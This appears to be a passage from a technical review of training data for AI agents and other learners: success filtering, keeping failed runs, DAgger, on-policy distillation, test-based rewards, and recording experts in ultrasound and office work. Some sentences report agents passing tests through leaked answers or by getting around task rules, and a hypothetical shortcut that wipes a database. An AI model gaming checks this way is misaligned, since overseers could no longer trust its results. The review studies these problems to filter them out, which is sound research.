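Copying an expert that sees more than the learner can still work well. Engineers often train a robot by training an expert in a simulator that reveals the exact state, then training a second policy to imitate it from camera images. Song and colleagues studied when this works, using a theoretical model in which each observation identifies the state correctly except with a small probability δ. If the environment is deterministic, the learner can combine its observations over time and become steadily more certain of the state. With a perfect memory, its total loss stays roughly proportional to δ, however long the task. If chance keeps changing the state, old observations become less useful, and in the worst case the mismatch with the expert grows with δ times the number of steps, even if the learner has a longer memory.

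Their experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert had the exact state, while the learner had the last three images. Without random noise, a learner that received the expert's corrections did best on all three and trained faster than reinforcement learning from images. Plain behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. When the researchers added random noise to the movements of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning pulled ahead as the noise increased.

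The behaviour-cloning results also bear on whether errors grow with the length of a task. Foster and colleagues found that errors didn't grow when the clones had the same view as their expert. Song and colleagues ran a similar test with clones that had only images, and the shortfall grew clearly with the number of steps, even after they adjusted for the scale of the rewards. They suggest that the cause is the mismatch between what the expert and the learner can see, rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

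The images in these three tasks show most of what matters, so the learner doesn't have to gather more information. This makes the tasks a mild case, and diagnosis and debugging are probably harder.

Song and colleagues also found that the best performer isn't always the best expert to copy. They trained several experts with different amounts of random noise in their movements, then had learners imitate them in an environment with a fixed, moderate amount. Learners did better copying some of the experts trained with more noise than copying the expert trained with that same moderate amount. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Experts trained with more noise tend to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two of those states hurts a learner's performance less. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no noise.

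## Keeping only the successes

Developers routinely have a model or an expert attempt many tasks, then choose training data with a success filter, a rule that keeps only the attempts that ended well. The filter relies on outcomes that nobody knew until the attempts were over. It can therefore distort the record of the process even when each kept attempt is recorded in full, with every search and test result.

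### How a filter changes the mix

Suppose an agent meets the same kind of bug many times. It makes a quick guess 80% of the time, and the guess works 20% of the time. Otherwise it diagnoses the bug carefully, which works 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the share of each action a among the successes:

p(a | success) = p(a) · p(success | a) / Σ p(b) · p(success | b), summed over all actions b

Of 100 attempts, 80 are guesses, which produce 16 successes, and 20 are careful diagnoses, which produce 18. The filter keeps these 34 successful runs, 53% of which show careful diagnosis. A model that copied them exactly would diagnose carefully 53% of the time instead of 20%, and would fix 57% of bugs instead of 34%.

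For a single choice like this one, filtering never lowers the success rate. If w(a) is the chance that action a works, the old success rate is the average of w over the agent's choices, and the new one is the average of w² divided by the average of w. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the new rate is at least as high as the old one.

But 16 of the 34 kept runs (47%) still show a guess, and all of those guesses work. The filter removed the 64 failed guesses, which were the only evidence that guessing fails four times in five. Both methods always succeed in the remaining data, so the only thing that would lead a model to favor diagnosis is that it appears slightly more often.

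Filters usually keep or discard whole runs, which limits the damage. If the agent guesses, sees a test fail, and then diagnoses and fixes the bug, the run succeeds and the filter keeps the failed guess along with the recovery. The filter removes only failures that the agent didn't recover from before the run ended.

Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. If half the tasks are easy, and the agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, nine in ten of the kept runs will come from easy tasks.

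### Skill and luck

Some successes come more from luck than from the method. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling game in which the recorded player chose each of three actions equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. The third also loses on average, and never pays exactly 1.

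Suppose a model copies only the plays that scored 1. Two thirds of them used the safe action and one third used the gamble. The model will therefore gamble a third of the time and average 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. Always playing safe would score 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

A success filter reflects how often an action works but not what happens when it fails. A coding agent's shortcut that fixes nine bugs in ten and wipes a database on the tenth would do better under the filter than a method that fixes eight in ten and fails harmlessly.

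Paster and colleagues also prove when the problem disappears. Copying the attempts that reached a goal will reliably reach it if and only if the following holds at every step t:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal reached)

The condition is that learning an attempt succeeded must not change the odds of what the environment did along the way. The gambling game breaks this condition because the gamble wins every time in the kept plays but only half the time in reality. A deterministic environment always satisfies it, since the same actions lead to the same states. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly.

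Keeping only the successes can reward luck in software too, even though the same edit to the same code nearly always gives the same test result. Paster and colleagues point out that a task can also be unpredictable because the agent can't see everything. An agent that hasn't read most of the code may guess at a fix without knowing whether it will work. A lucky guess would work again on the same bug, but not on the next one that looks like it.

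Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts by what the player did and labels each attempt with the average result of its group. In the bug example, every guess would be labelled 0.2, including the 16 that worked, and every diagnosis 0.9. A developer could then ask the model for behaviour labelled 0.9. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.80 for a model whose labels were the actual results. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57. The averages depend on the failed attempts, so nobody can calculate them from an archive of successes.

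### Training on a model's own successes

Many developers now filter a model's own attempts and train it on the ones they keep. An early example is *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). A language model writes its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tune the model on it, and repeat. Rejection sampling is the general name for making many attempts and keeping those that pass a check. The attempts may come from the model being trained or from a stronger one.

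*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes large-scale rejection sampling to prepare fine-tuning data for agents. When a task has no test suite, such as building an application from scratch, another agent checks the work. It installs the finished program, clicks through the main features and judges the appearance. The pipeline immediately rejects any program that won't run.

Much of the process's success comes from repeating it. In the bug example, one round of filtering raised careful diagnosis from 20% to 53% of the agent's choices. If the newly trained model attempts the bugs and the developers filter its attempts, the share rises to 84%, and after another round to 96%. Each round multiplies the odds of diagnosis by 90/20, or 4.5. Failed guesses affect the training data even though they are left out of it, because a smaller share of guesses than of diagnoses survives each round. An archive of finished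 work gives developers only one round, since the experts don't go back and work again with the improved mix of methods.

Repeating a task that the model never solves doesn't help, because there are no successful attempts to keep. For such questions, *STaR* gives the model the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads to it. This recovers more examples, but the reasoning, like the explanations in rebuilt pull requests, was written with the answer already available.

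*FailForge* (2026) compared several ways to get usable runs on coding tasks that an agent kept failing. Doubling the number of attempts yielded runs that trained an agent to solve 63.0% of test problems on the first try. Giving the agent a hint written for each task raised this to 63.8%. The *FailForge* method, which draws general procedures from the failures and lets the agent try again with them, raised it to 66.2%. The hints turned more failures into successes than the general procedures did, but the agent trained on those runs was weaker, possibly because a hint lets the agent skip the part of the work it most needs to learn.

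It is less clear whether to collect several successes on the same task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that adding more correct solutions per question steadily improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning problem. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a study of agents that use the command line, adding a second solution to each task raised the score only from 53.2% to 53.9%. Spending the same budget on new tasks in new environments raised it to 56.0%. If new environments matter more than extra solutions, a filter that discards every run from the hardest environments may hurt performance.

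### Leaving the failures in

*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the interactions an agent needs to learn to diagnose problems. Several studies have tested whether this matters by training the same model with and without failed runs. Three of these comparisons use Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as compiling code, configuring a system or training a small model.

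*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at synthetic tasks. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Terminal-Universe* used a stronger teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, and a 27-billion-parameter student. Some of its tasks involve one software project, and others require the agent to change one project using information from another. The table shows the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved, with the number of training runs in brackets. The *Terminal-Universe* scores are from a slightly newer version of the benchmark.

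| Experiment | All runs | Successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues, 8B | 12.4% (264,207) | 5.1% (83,448) |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B | 15.7% (5,700) | 10.1% (2,300) |
| Cheng and colleagues, 14B | 21.3% (5,700) | 15.7% (2,300) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, one project | 56.0% (35,100) | 56.4% (25,400) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, two projects | 53.2% (7,100) | 55.4% (3,500) |

Pi and colleagues suggest that failed runs teach a model about realistic errors and how to recover from them. But their unfiltered set was more than three times as large as the filtered one, so the drop from 12.4% to 5.1% may partly reflect having less data. This is less likely, though still possible, because they also found that training on 139,841 runs from one type of synthetic task gave 12.4%, and adding 124,366 runs from another type left the score unchanged.

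Most of the drop came from removing runs that the teacher had not finished. Training on the 104,603 finished runs, whether or not they passed the tests, gave 6.7%. Also removing those that failed lowered this to 5.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. So the experiment is better evidence for keeping unfinished runs than for keeping wrong answers.

To control for quantity, Cheng and colleagues trained the same models on a reduced set of 2,300 runs, the same number as in the success-only set. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% with the reduced set and 10.1% with successes only, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% and 15.7%. So the smaller quantity alone accounts for about 3.3 of the 5.6 points that each model lost to filtering.

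The remaining 2.3 points amount to two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The difference has the same direction in both models, but that is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues propose that the failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more error correction. Their design can't separate these explanations. For that, they would have needed to train one model on the teacher's successes and another on its failures at the same tasks.

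The *Terminal-Universe* results suggest the opposite. On the one-project tasks, removing the failures cut the data by more than a quarter without lowering the score. On the two-project tasks, removing them halved the data, and the score rose by 2.2 points. Each score is an average of six evaluations, but single evaluations varied by 2 or 3 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

The studies may disagree because their student models differed in strength. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model that both Pi's and Cheng's teams used solved about 2% of the tasks, while the *Terminal-Universe* student solved 46%. A weak model can learn from a failed run how to issue commands and read the output, but copying the run's wrong decisions may do more harm to a model that already has these skills. This is a guess, because none of the three studies trained both a weak and a strong model on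 the same runs.

The source of the runs seems to matter more than whether they succeeded. *Terminal-Universe* also trained its student on 35,800 runs from public collections, which lowered the average score from 47.0% to 36.7%. Training on the stronger teacher's attempts at reconstructed versions of the tasks raised the score to 52.1%. The researchers deliberately kept the teacher's failures in this comparison.

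A middle course is to keep the useful part of an attempt. For long sessions with a series of requests, *Terminal-Universe* cut off any failed requests at the end and kept the session if at least two earlier requests had passed. It left in failures that the agent later fixed. Adding these sessions raised the score on a test of long sessions from 18.4 to 21.0. Without checks on each request, the score was 18.8. However, the checks also gave the teacher feedback as it worked, so selection may not explain the whole difference. *daVinci-Dev* instead used the failed runs in mid-training but only the successful ones in fine-tuning.

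### Runs that nobody tested

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, asked whether agents' training runs need checking at all. They told a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, that there was a bug connected with a randomly chosen function, and it made some change to the code. The same model then wrote a pull-request description of that change. In a second run, it tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers scored the second run by the share of changed lines it had recovered:

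r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines changed in the first and second runs. At no point did anyone run a test suite to decide which data to use.

Shen and colleagues trained models on second runs that met different thresholds for r, from no requirement to a perfect match, with up to 7,400 runs and three repetitions. The resulting agents performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified, and models trained on the first runs, which had nothing to match, did about as well. They therefore trained their main model on about 25,000 runs by a stronger teacher without requiring any match. The trained model solved 49.5% of the problems, close to the best open models of similar size at the time.

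This result is useful to anyone with private code and few tests, but it shows less about failure than it may appear to, because a run with no required match hasn't necessarily failed. The teacher may have made a different but good change, or the original change may have been poor. The statistical test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066, which is just short of the usual standard for significance but doesn't establish that the thresholds are equivalent.

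Removing the teacher's written reasoning made a clearer difference. When the researchers kept only its commands, the score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%. Cutting the last few steps off long runs did no harm. Models trained on these runs scored 43.0%, compared with 40.6% for models trained on runs that fitted within the length limit. The longer runs probably came from harder tasks, and an agent often spends its last steps submitting finished work.

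Shen and colleagues think that a model can still learn from an incorrect run how to explore a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. They expect checking to matter more once a model has learned all it can from unchecked runs. That would fit the results in *Terminal-Universe*, where filtering worked better with the stronger student.

### Selecting for method instead of outcome

A run can succeed for bad reasons. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes runs that passed because the agent had found a leaked answer or got around the rules of the task. The developers had a language model review each run and excluded the ones that passed in these ways. They kept unfinished runs if the agent had gathered evidence, revised its ideas and responded to errors.

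Selecting among successes can also help. *Meta-Task* (2026) started with 5,004 runs that had passed their tests and used a language model to remove those it judged to be poor work. Training on the remaining 3,221 raised the average score by 3.3 points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, ranked 155,144 successful runs with a simple program that looked for signs of inefficiency, such as opening the same files repeatedly or taking a long time to make an edit. Agents trained on the top-ranked runs did better than those trained on random or bottom-ranked ones.

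These two results complicate the case for preserving the search process. Repeated file inspection is part of how an agent searches, and removing runs with a lot of it improved the trained agents.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared the two kinds of selection in agents that fine-tune other language models on their own. Selecting training runs by the agent's behaviour led to an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for selecting by outcome. Selecting by outcome improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for selecting by behaviour. But in two settings, the agent trained on runs selected by outcome never completed a successful training run, while the agent trained on runs selected by behaviour completed at least one in every setting. Which method looks better therefore depends partly on whether reliability is counted.

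### Labelling failures as failures

In most of these experiments, the model learns to imitate failed and successful runs alike. The developers could instead tell it which runs failed. Cheng and colleagues tried a crude version of this, training the model to make every action in a failed run less likely. The model scored 9.0% and 14.6%, lower than when they discarded the failures. A failed run usually contains many sensible steps, and the training made those less likely too.

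Wang, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used a gentler method in *Learning from Failure*. They added a note to each training task saying whether the attempt that followed succeeded or failed, then asked for a success when they used the model. This worked better than training on successes alone or mixing in the failures without a note. In the bug example, this method would return the 64 failed guesses to the training data, so the model could learn that guessing usually fails.

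A model can learn a lot from answers labeled as wrong when those answers are short. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one phase of training, each additional wrong answer could improve a language model's accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one. The study covers language models in general, not agents. When an agent takes forty steps, a single label for the whole attempt gives the model little help in finding the step that went wrong.

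Chemistry has the same problem on a larger scale, because journals mostly publish reactions that worked. A model trained on them sees few combinations of chemicals that fail to react. In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022) studied how chemists' choices about which experiments to run and report affect models that predict reaction yields, and found that negative examples were especially important. In *Negative Chemical Data Boosts Language Models in Reaction Outcome Prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict reaction products, using as few as 20 successful reactions and at least 40 times as many failures. Their data included failures because it came from controlled sets and systematic laboratory screening, which record experiments that don't work.

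## Recording the process or letting the model practise

Experts in other fields could record their work, including failures, as chemists do in laboratory screening. Developers could instead let a model attempt the work and learn from what happens. The table compares what each approach adds to a collection of finished work.

| Missing from finished work | Recording an expert | Letting the model practise |
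|---|---|---|
| States the expert never reached | Still missing | Supplied wherever the model goes wrong |
| Failed steps | The expert's | The model's |
| Poor views | Supplied if the recorder keeps every frame | Supplied only by real scans or a realistic simulator |
| How often attempts fail | The expert's rate | The model's own rate |
| What was known at each moment | Supplied, except for what the expert remembered or inferred | Supplied in full |

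Recording takes up experts' time and raises privacy problems. Practice requires somewhere safe to make mistakes and some way of judging the results.

### Instruments in the scanning room

*Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* (Drukker, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes PULSE, a University of Oxford project that produced one of the most thorough recordings of clinical work. A computer saves everything on the ultrasound machine's screen at 30 frames per second. An eye tracker below the monitor records where the sonographer is looking, a sensor on the probe measures its motion 100 times a second, and two microphones record speech. Software then finds in the video when the sonographer froze the picture, saved an image or changed a setting. The sonographers scan as they normally would, and they and the pregnant women give written consent.

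In one typical 44-minute scan, the sonographer saved 35 images and clips. The gaze data show where the sonographer was looking, which even the full video does not. In one clip, the fetus's profile is on the screen and seems to be the subject, but the eye tracker shows that the sonographer is studying the brain.

The motion sensor records the probe's orientation and acceleration but doesn't directly measure its position on the abdomen. US-GuideNet, an early guidance program that used a similar sensor, could suggest how to turn the probe but not where to slide it, as Schueler, van Gorp and van Sloun (2026) note in *Ultrasound Operator Guidance Using World Modeling and Retrieval Based Action Planning*. Someone also has to label the video. An ultrasound expert and seven image-analysis scientists labelled clips from 62 PULSE scans by the part of the body shown, and agreed with one another 76.1%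 of the time. A neural network trained on their labels then labelled another 279 scans.

British guidelines for the mid-pregnancy scan don't set an order for the required views. The PULSE team studied 496 scans by 14 operators and found that no two followed the same sequence (Drukker, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical workflow of sonographers performing fetal anomaly ultrasound scans*). This alone is weak evidence that the operators followed different plans. The average scan had 39 freezes or saves, so exact matches would be rare even if everyone followed roughly the same plan, and labelling errors would make them rarer.

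Other figures are more convincing. Sonographers most often started with the head, but in only 24.4% of scans, and the most common sequence of four structures appeared in 4.2%. They captured the heart about seven times per scan, often leaving it and coming back. Drukker and colleagues conclude that experts scan opportunistically, taking whichever view the fetus's position allows.

Saved images with timestamps can show the order in which the sonographer took them, but not what was visible just before each choice. A model would need that information to learn opportunistic scanning. The PULSE analysis has a milder form of this limitation because it covers only the few seconds around each freeze or save, not the searching in between.

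### From recorded movements to advice

In *VA-Adapter*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained programs to guide an operator's probe movements during a heart scan. Two sonographers, each with over ten years' experience, performed 356 scans on 178 adults using a probe attached to a robotic arm. The arm measured the probe's exact position and orientation, which gave 1.31 million pairs of images and movements.

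The sonographers marked the moments when they reached each of ten standard views. Let Tᵢ be a matrix that describes the probe's position and orientation at frame i, and Tⱼ the same for standard view j. The training label for frame i is

aᵢ→ⱼ = Tᵢ⁻¹ Tⱼ

The label for frame i is the single movement that would have taken the probe from its position at that frame to the standard view. This may differ from what the sonographer did next. If she spent ten seconds sliding the wrong way, every frame from those seconds still has a label that points to the standard view. The label depends on hindsight, since nobody knew at frame i where that view would be. But the model's input contains only what was available at the time, so the program can use the same kind of input in a real scan.

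Probe tracking therefore allows a calculation like Pomerleau's for poor views, as long as the sonographer eventually found a good one. The calculation doesn't cover positions that only a novice would reach, and the direct route to the good view may be impractical if a rib is in the way.

The best program that used only the current frame had an average error of 8.21 millimetres and 8.52 degrees along each axis. A program that also used three earlier frames and the probe's movements between them had average errors of 5.40 millimetres and 6.74 degrees. A heart ultrasound shows one slice of a three-dimensional organ, so several slices give a better idea of where the probe is.

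The results also suggest that a model learns little about moving a probe from finished examinations. Developers had pretrained the best single-frame program on over a million heart ultrasound videos paired with experts' reports. Another program, pretrained on ordinary photographs, had almost the same position error, at 8.22 millimetres. Heart-specific pretraining seemed to help more when programs could use earlier frames, though those programs also differed in design.

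Wang and colleagues tested their programs only on recorded scans, where a wrong suggestion had no effect on the next image. Schueler and colleagues went further with a program for scanning the carotid arteries in the neck. It uses a database of recorded frames and probe movements as a world model, a model that predicts the result of an action. The program finds the ten recorded frames most similar to the current image and looks up where the probe went next in each recording, or where it had come from. It repeats this from the new frames to build plans of up to six moves, gives the operator the first move of the best plan, and starts again with the next image.

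In simulated scans based on recordings of 13 volunteers who were not in the database, the program reached the target view 86% of the time, compared with 52% and 43% for programs modelled on two earlier methods. However, after each suggested move, the simulation jumped to the nearest frame in the volunteer's recording. The program could never reach positions the original operator hadn't visited, where errors would be most likely to compound.

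A very small live test published in October 2026 avoided this problem. One operator scanned three healthy volunteers and had 30 seconds to find each of six views, with two attempts per program. The new program led the operator to 15 of the 18 views (83%) at least once, against 13 (72%) for the earlier method that had scored 43% in simulation. The operator didn't know which program was giving the advice, but had also made the recordings for the database and was presumably good at finding these arteries. A better test would use the medical students in Copenhagen who asked where to move the probe next.

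### Recording office work

Companies that want agents to use ordinary software face a similar shortage of recordings. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional pictures of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, as LeadDev reported in *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* gives using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of what agents would learn, and finished documents and spreadsheets don't record these actions.

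Critics called the programme workplace surveillance under another name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*. Meta replied that it would not use the data in performance reviews and that it protected sensitive content. Employees may also have worried about a memo from Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the memo, which described a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

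By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month the company paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been visible to everyone at Meta, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended in September.

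The leak undermined Meta's assurance about sensitive content, and it illustrates why office work is harder to record than an ultrasound scan. The PULSE software removes patients' details before it saves the video, which is possible because they appear in predictable places on the screen. But an employee may type a password, a medical detail or a colleague's salary into any window. Google's logs of code edits, used to train DIDACT, cover a much narrower activity than office work.

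Recordings like Meta's may also be less complete than they seem. A model can learn from a keystroke or click only if the recording also shows what the employee was looking at when they made it. If the software takes screenshots only occasionally, many clicks will have no matching image.

### Asking an expert about the learner's mistakes

No recording of an expert includes mistakes that only the learner makes. The standard way to collect examples of what to do after such mistakes is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the 2011 paper that also analysed compounding errors.

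1. The expert performs the task, and the trainer uses the recorded states and actions to train a first policy.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, and the trainer saves the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The trainer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the trainer keeps the policy that does best in a final check.

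The expert may also take control for some of the steps during early rounds, when the policy is still poor.

On a task of T steps, let ε_N be the average error, over the states collected in all N rounds, of the single policy that fits them best. Ross and colleagues prove that, after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + c

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert then takes over, and c does not grow with T. For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% and u equal to 2, the extra cost is at most 2 plus the constant, compared with 100 under the T²ε bound for behaviour cloning.

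The proof treats each round as a test of the current policy in the states it reaches. Because each new policy fits all the data so far, the policies' average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If this average is close to ε_N, at least one of the policies must have an error that low in the states it reaches itself.

The guarantee is weak when ε_N or u is large. If no available policy can imitate the expert in all the collected states, ε_N will be large. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, but the loss for a neural network generally isn't convex in its weights.

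The researchers' experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows how the extra labels help. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. Its clone sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because no demonstration showed how to get out, and more demonstrations didn't help. Under DAgger, the learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free. They covered about 3,000 units of levels roughly 4,250 units long. Letting the expert take some of the steps in early rounds helped slightly, probably because it produced fewer near-identical frames of Mario stuck in one place.

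On a handwriting task, where the model used its guess at one letter to help read the next, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes just a small part of the next input, so errors were less likely to build up. This kind of practice should therefore matter most for models whose actions largely determine their next input, such as a coding agent or a program that guides a probe.

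The main drawback is the labelling required. In the Mario experiment, 20 rounds of 5,000 examples required 100,000 labels, which a program with full access to the game could easily supply. A person would find the work tedious and may find it hard to judge the right steering angle while someone else is driving. For their robot furniture task, Zeng and colleagues used a variant in which the expert takes over shortly before a failure. Someone had to go through every failed run and mark when to intervene, so the team tested only five chunk lengths instead of the 15 used elsewhere.

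Their corrections mostly fixed simple slips, such as missing the hole for the table leg. They didn't stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg without inserting it. The expert decided when to stop aligning based on how long it had already been doing so, which the robot couldn't tell from its two frames of memory. Labelling every state the learner reaches may therefore not teach it to act correctly if the expert's labels depend on information the learner doesn't have.

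### A teacher model that grades every word

For language models, another model can do the labelling. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, calculates which words it would have considered likely at each point. Training then makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. For a question x and an answer y written by the student, it reduces

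Σ D( π_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ), summed over the tokens t in y

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, and D measures how far apart they are. If the student makes a mistake in the third line, the teacher's predictions for the fourth line show how to continue from that mistake. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as a tireless expert.

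In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as a simple version of this, in which the student learns from the tokens the teacher chose rather than from the teacher's full set of probabilities. The student practises only in states that the teacher reached.

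On-policy distillation has become common. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. In that study, the teacher's signal was most clearly useful on failing attempts, which finished answers leave out. It reliably pushed the student towards success on those attempts, but when the student was already on the right track, the signal was noisy and only weakly related to the ideal correction.

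A student model doesn't always learn more from a stronger teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) trained the same small model with two teachers of broadly similar ability. The student learned more from the teacher whose predictions initially overlapped more with its own, even though that teacher scored slightly lower on benchmarks. If the teacher and student approach problems very differently, the teacher's predictions may be of little use for continuing the student's attempt.

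The student's attempts may not need to be fresh, either. According to *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), training on a stored collection of the student's answers often works better than generating new ones throughout training, and how much the models overlap at the start helps predict which method to use. Reusing stored answers also takes less compute. The result suggests that having examples of the student's own mistakes often matters more than updating them as the student improves.

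Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which a copy of the student grades the student's attempts using extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback on the attempt. The student learns to work without this information.

Self-distillation puts finished work to a new use, informing the teacher's judgement of the student's process. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that, for a student of 1.7 billion parameters, a summarised solution made the teacher's signal nearly twice as accurate as a full trace did, but it was slightly worse for a smaller student. A teacher that knows the answer may also repeat the problem with the two closed doors by favouring going straight to the answer when the student first needs to look for evidence.

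### Rewards from tests

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if a program can check the result. Suppose a coding agent's run earns a reward r of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Write π(run) for the probability that the model takes the actions in that run, and ∇ for the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The direction that most increases the expected reward is

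∇E[r] = E[ r · ∇ log π(run) ] = P(success) · E[ ∇ log π(run) | success ]

Failed runs have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to the update. One small step of reinforcement learning is therefore, on average, the same as one small step of training the model to imitate its own successful runs.

Many algorithms subtract the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward, so that a failed run makes its own actions less likely. This leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged but makes each estimate of it less noisy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used one such algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to prepare the teachers in its experiments.

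Reinforcement learning therefore differs from copying an archive of successes mainly because the model learns from its own attempts and keeps making new ones as it changes. When it finds a better way of working, later attempts build on it. In Qin and colleagues' Countdown experiment, this let a model surpass the search program it had copied. In Song and colleagues' experiments with a simulated dog and humanoid, reinforcement learning overtook imitation as random noise increased.

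These models were small, and the methods are harder to compare in large models because developers usually train them by copying first and then apply reinforcement learning. This order helps when a model rarely succeeds at a task. If it solves the task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, and without one the model learns nothing from that task. If copying first raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 rises to 56%.

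A reward also covers only what the test measures. An agent can earn it by exploiting a leaked answer, and a passing test doesn't show that the code is easy to maintain. Recordings of an expert may show good habits that no test checks for.

### Practice without patients

Coding agents can practise easily because a computer can create thousands of copies of a project, run them at once and delete them afterwards. Building the copies takes some work, but developers have already done it on a large scale. Medicine has no equivalent, because a doctor can't give the same patient 16 different treatments to see which one works, and the outcome of a single treatment may take months to appear.

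The difficulty varies within medicine. Ultrasound uses no ionising radiation, and healthy volunteers can take part, so a learner could practise moving a probe under supervision without much danger. But a million attempts of 30 seconds each, as in the carotid test, would take 347 days of uninterrupted scanning. Endoscopy is invasive, and practising drug treatment on patients by trial and error would be unacceptable.

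Simulators can supply some of the missing attempts. In *Scanning While Imagining*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one from CT scans whose organs were already labelled. A CT scan is three-dimensional, so software can calculate which organs an ultrasound slice would cross at any position and angle. The researchers generated 1,839 probe paths with 63,164 positions from 24 patients' scans, without recording a sonographer.

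They used these paths to train a world model that predicts which organs will come into view, and where, as the probe moves. A planning program then simulates many possible paths, picks the shortest one predicted to reach the target, and replans after each short movement. In simulations with four other patients' CT scans, it found the gallbladder in 77.5% of attempts and the pancreas in 75.0%. With a real robotic arm and a phantom (an artificial model of the body), it reached the target in 73.7% of attempts.

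All these tests gave the program the correct organ labels, so it never had to recognise an organ in a real ultrasound image, with its shadows and speckle. The experiments therefore tested navigation but not recognition, which may be the harder problem. The CT scans also can't show how organs shift as a patient breathes or change shape under the probe.

Even so, the study shows that the type of end product matters. A saved ultrasound image contains one slice, but a saved CT scan contains enough data to calculate thousands of slices that nobody chose to view, including poor ones. A merged code change is like the CT scan when the whole repository and its tests are available, because an agent can then make mistakes the original developer never made and see the results.

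The simulated patients described earlier could be used to train models in diagnosis as well as to test them. But a language model invented some of the patients' test results, so a model that practised on them might learn habits that suit the simulator rather than real disease.

### What several stages of training leave in place

The fourth premise of the argument against end products, that nothing else in a model's training supplies what they leave out, is now mostly false for leading language models, at least in mathematics and coding. Their developers combine pretraining on text with supervised fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning and training on agents' runs, and several of these stages include the model's own failures.

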